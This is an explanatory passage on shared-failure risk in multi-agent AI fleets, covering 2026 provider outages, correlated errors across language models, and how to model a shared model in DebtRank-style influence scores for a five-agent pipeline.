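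### Outages and faulty updates

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives each company's explanation. OpenAI reported a routing error that began at about 7:43 a.m. Pacific Time and was fixed at about 8:17. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem whose effects ended by 9:16. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, confirmed an outage at its compute centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners".

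Outages are common, but it is unusual for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to go down at once, as Walker (2026) pointed out in *Widespread AI outage underway* on the morning it happened. The companies have identified no common cause. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the overlap was a coincidence or the result of an unseen shared dependency. Either way, an operator who had spread agents across the three providers could have lost all of them at the same time.

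A drop in quality is harder to notice than an outage. In April 2026, Anthropic reported in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that it had traced a month of complaints about worse responses to three changes. These affected its coding agent, its Cowork product and the Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, but not the API, through which other software calls the models directly. The fault was in the software around the model, so two agents could run on the same model and only one get worse. A list of which model each agent uses would not have shown which agents shared the faulty software.

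### Banks that hold the same assets

Banks have the same problem with investments. Two banks that own the same bonds both take a loss when the bonds lose value, even if neither has lent the other anything. A matrix of loans doesn't include this shared exposure. Caccioli describes how researchers represent it with a network that has two kinds of node, banks and assets, and links each bank to the assets it owns. An operator could map agents and their shared components in the same way.

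The agents' version is simpler in one way. A bank in trouble can push down asset prices by selling, so harm travels between banks and assets in both directions. An agent that fails doesn't normally damage the model it runs on, so the links go only from the component to the agents, unless agents can edit the component, as with a shared document.

### A shock that more agents can't dilute

Nagaraj and Lee analyse a fleet of agents that share a model. In their illustration, each agent causes some harm independently of the others, averaging 0.15. In 3% of cases, a shock to the shared model also adds 1 to the harm from every agent. The expected harm per agent is therefore 0.15 + 0.03, or 0.18.

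The expected value hides how bad the bad cases are, so Nagaraj and Lee use the expected shortfall, which is the average over the worst cases, here the worst 5%. In a large fleet, the independent harms average out to almost exactly 0.15 every time. The worst 5% of cases then contain all the shocks, which make up three fifths of them, so the expected shortfall is 0.15 + 0.6, or 0.75. In general, it approaches

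μ + Mp / (1 − τ)

where μ is the average independent harm, M is the size of the shock and p is its probability. The worst cases make up a share 1 − τ of the total, and p must not exceed that share. The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula. Without the shared shock, the expected shortfall would fall towards 0.15 as the fleet grew.

Nagaraj and Lee treat contagion between agents separately. When cq, the average number of agents that each compromised agent compromises through technical connections, exceeds 1, an outbreak can reach a share of the fleet, S, that satisfies

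S = 1 − e^(−cqS)

With cq at 2, this is 80%.

Dividing the fleet into isolated segments limits contagion. In the same example, 16 equal segments would confine an outbreak to 5% of the fleet. But that limit applies only when the outbreak starts in a single segment, and a faulty model starts an outbreak in every segment that uses it.

Running agents on different models can help with both problems. An attack written for one model may fail on another, which lowers cq, and a shock to one model reaches fewer agents. For irreversible harm, such as deleted data, Nagaraj and Lee give a formula in which the expected shortfall depends on the share of agents exposed to the shock. With their example values, reducing that share from all agents to half lowers the expected shortfall from 0.30 to 0.16.

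Even giving every agent a different model might not remove all of the shared risk. Nagaraj and Lee show that a fleet with no shared components can still have losses that don't average out if its agents defer to each other more when conditions are bad. They call this increase in deference a conjecture that no experiment has tested. In an experiment they cite, language models without special instructions followed the crowd less often than finance professionals did.

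The proofs assume a very large fleet, connections placed at random, and compromises that spread across each connection independently. All the parameters are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee say that estimating real values is a largely unsolved problem, since an operator may have seen only one fleet-wide failure or none. Their analysis is more useful for matching safeguards to kinds of failure than for predicting losses.

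### How often do different models make the same mistake?

Using several models helps only if they fail on different things, and they often don't. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

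Agreement among many models is weaker evidence than it looks because their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when the expected number would have been less than one if their errors were independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people's errors. Those forecasts came from older models, including GPT-4o, but the problem may grow as models improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

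Choosing models from different companies seems to help only a little. Kim and colleagues found somewhat more shared errors within a company than between companies. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) found no significant difference between same-company and cross-company pairs when seven models made trading decisions, although with only 21 pairs they could have missed a small one. They first removed the part of each model's trades that responded to mispricing. The rest was so similar across models that averaging any number of them would still leave about half the variance of a single model.

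Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a lower correlation can make so little difference. If two models are wrong at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate at which both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity to judge whether it treats a claim as true. Pairs from different model families had an average correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 within a family. If two models are each wrong 10% of the time, the lower correlation reduces their rate of shared errors only from 4.2% to 3.3%, while independent models would share 1%. In the actual tests, both models accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time across families and 9.8% within them. With another type of classifier, the pairs from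 different families did slightly worse.

Diversity can still help. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had various agents and models write the same program, then ran the 48 versions that passed a first check on a million test cases. At least two versions failed on the same case 429 times, against 115 expected if failures were independent. Yet a single version failed 387 times on average, while a vote among three versions failed 131 times on average. In the Colombian test, a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The programming test compared voting with the average version, which is easier to beat than the best one.

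Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. In those cases the specification was the common cause, so replacing the models might not have helped.

All these tests gave every model the same task, but Searcher and Coder have different jobs, so the results apply most directly to agents that check each other. If Tester and Coder run on the same model, Tester may overlook the very mistakes that Coder tends to make. An estimate of the weight from Coder to Tester based on inserting artificial errors into Coder's work would then be too low.

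### Adding the shared model to the network

The simplest fix is to add the shared model as a sixth node. Suppose its failure would harm each of the five agents with a weight of 0.5, an invented number like the other weights. The model's value weight is zero because people use it only through the agents, and each agent keeps its value weight of 0.2.

If the model fails completely, every agent reaches a distress level of 0.5 at step 2. In the 2012 version of DebtRank, each agent then passes on its distress once. Searcher stays at 0.5, while Planner rises to the cap of 1, Coder to 0.9, Tester to 0.75 and Reporter to 0.85. The total is 4.0, which gives the model a DebtRank of 0.80. The model's failure causes 0.50 of this directly, and the agents add the other 0.30 by misleading each other.

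The influence score is half the sum of the agents' scores, divided by λ:

0.5 × (1.41 + 1 + 0.80 + 0.62 + 0) / 0.640 = 2.99

No agent harms the model, so λ and the other agents' scores don't change.

| Node | DebtRank, 2012 version | DebtRank, 2015 revision | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared model** | 0.80 | 0.90 | 2.99 |
| **Searcher** | 0.517 | 0.552 | 1.41 |
| **Planner** | 0.352 | 0.352 | 1 |
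| **Coder** | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.80 |
| **Tester** | 0.202 | 0.225 | 0.62 |
| **Reporter** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model ranks first in all three columns, and would still do so with any weight above 0.30 in the 2012 version, 0.17 in the revision and about 0.23 by influence. The measures can therefore account for a shared component, but only if someone thinks to include it in the network.

Linking the agents to each other misrepresents the shared model. If five agents never communicate, but every pair is given a link of weight 0.3 to reflect their similar errors, the network has a principal eigenvalue of 1.2. This would suggest that small failures grow as they circulate, although no failures pass between the agents.

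The added node also shows the effect of using a second model. Suppose Searcher and Planner stay on the first model and the other three agents move to the second, with all the weights still at 0.5. In the 2015 revision, the two models score 0.65 and 0.71, compared with 0.90 for the single model. The drop is modest because errors still travel through the agents' messages. If each model is as likely to fail as the single one was, and they rarely fail together, failures are smaller but about twice as frequent, so the expected loss rises by about half.

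### Estimating the model's weights

The weight from the model to an agent depends on what goes wrong. In an outage, it is 1 unless the agent can switch to another provider. For a faulty update, the operator can estimate the weight with the same paired runs used for the other links, but with a deliberately degraded model instead of an inserted error.

Mistakes that the model makes in normal use are harder to attribute. Nagaraj and Lee note that a hidden common cause and contagion between agents look alike in aggregate data. An operator can tell them apart by running the agents without messages between them. Failures that still coincide must have a shared cause, such as the model or the task.

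When there is no answer key, Gorbett and colleagues suggest testing for shared errors by giving two models both a claim and its opposite, such as "x > y" and "x < y". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. This gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one look as if they are both right.

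Correlations between pairs of agents are not enough to set the weights. Suppose three agents are each wrong on half of all questions, and any two are both wrong on a quarter, as independent agents would be. All three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none without changing the figures for pairs. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this in general and finds that it matters in practice. All 67 models in one test, from 21 providers, failed on the same 5.2% of maths problems, while the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the true rate is uncertain. The operator should record which agents fail on each task, since a table of correlations omits this.

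### When a group shock works better

The operator can put the agents that share the model into distress directly, as Group DebtRank does, instead of adding a node. If all five start at 0.5, they end at the same levels as with the added node. The score has to include the initial distress, because otherwise the complete failure of all five agents would score zero.

The two approaches differ when a fault affects different agents on different occasions. A weight of 0.5 could mean that a faulty model always leaves an agent half impaired, or that the agent fails completely half the time. The table compares three possibilities, using the 2012 version:

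| Effect of a faulty model | Average share of value in distress | Chance that all five agents fail completely |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent is always half impaired | 0.80 | 0% |
| Each agent fails half the time, independently | 0.73 | 6% |
| All five agents fail together half the time | 0.50 | 50% |

Testing one agent at a time would give a weight of 0.5 in all three cases, and the added node would score 0.80. That score is right for an update that makes every response somewhat worse. If the agents fail together, the score overstates the average harm, because agents that have already failed can't be harmed further. It also doesn't show the 50% chance of losing everything, which may be what the operator most needs to know. For agents that fail together, it is better to run a separate group shock for each set that did so in the tests, then report the worst results alongside the average.

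Neither approach works for backup agents, because testing them one at a time gives each a weight near zero. If two search agents back each other up and run on the same model, the operator has to make both fail in the same run and measure what happens to Planner.
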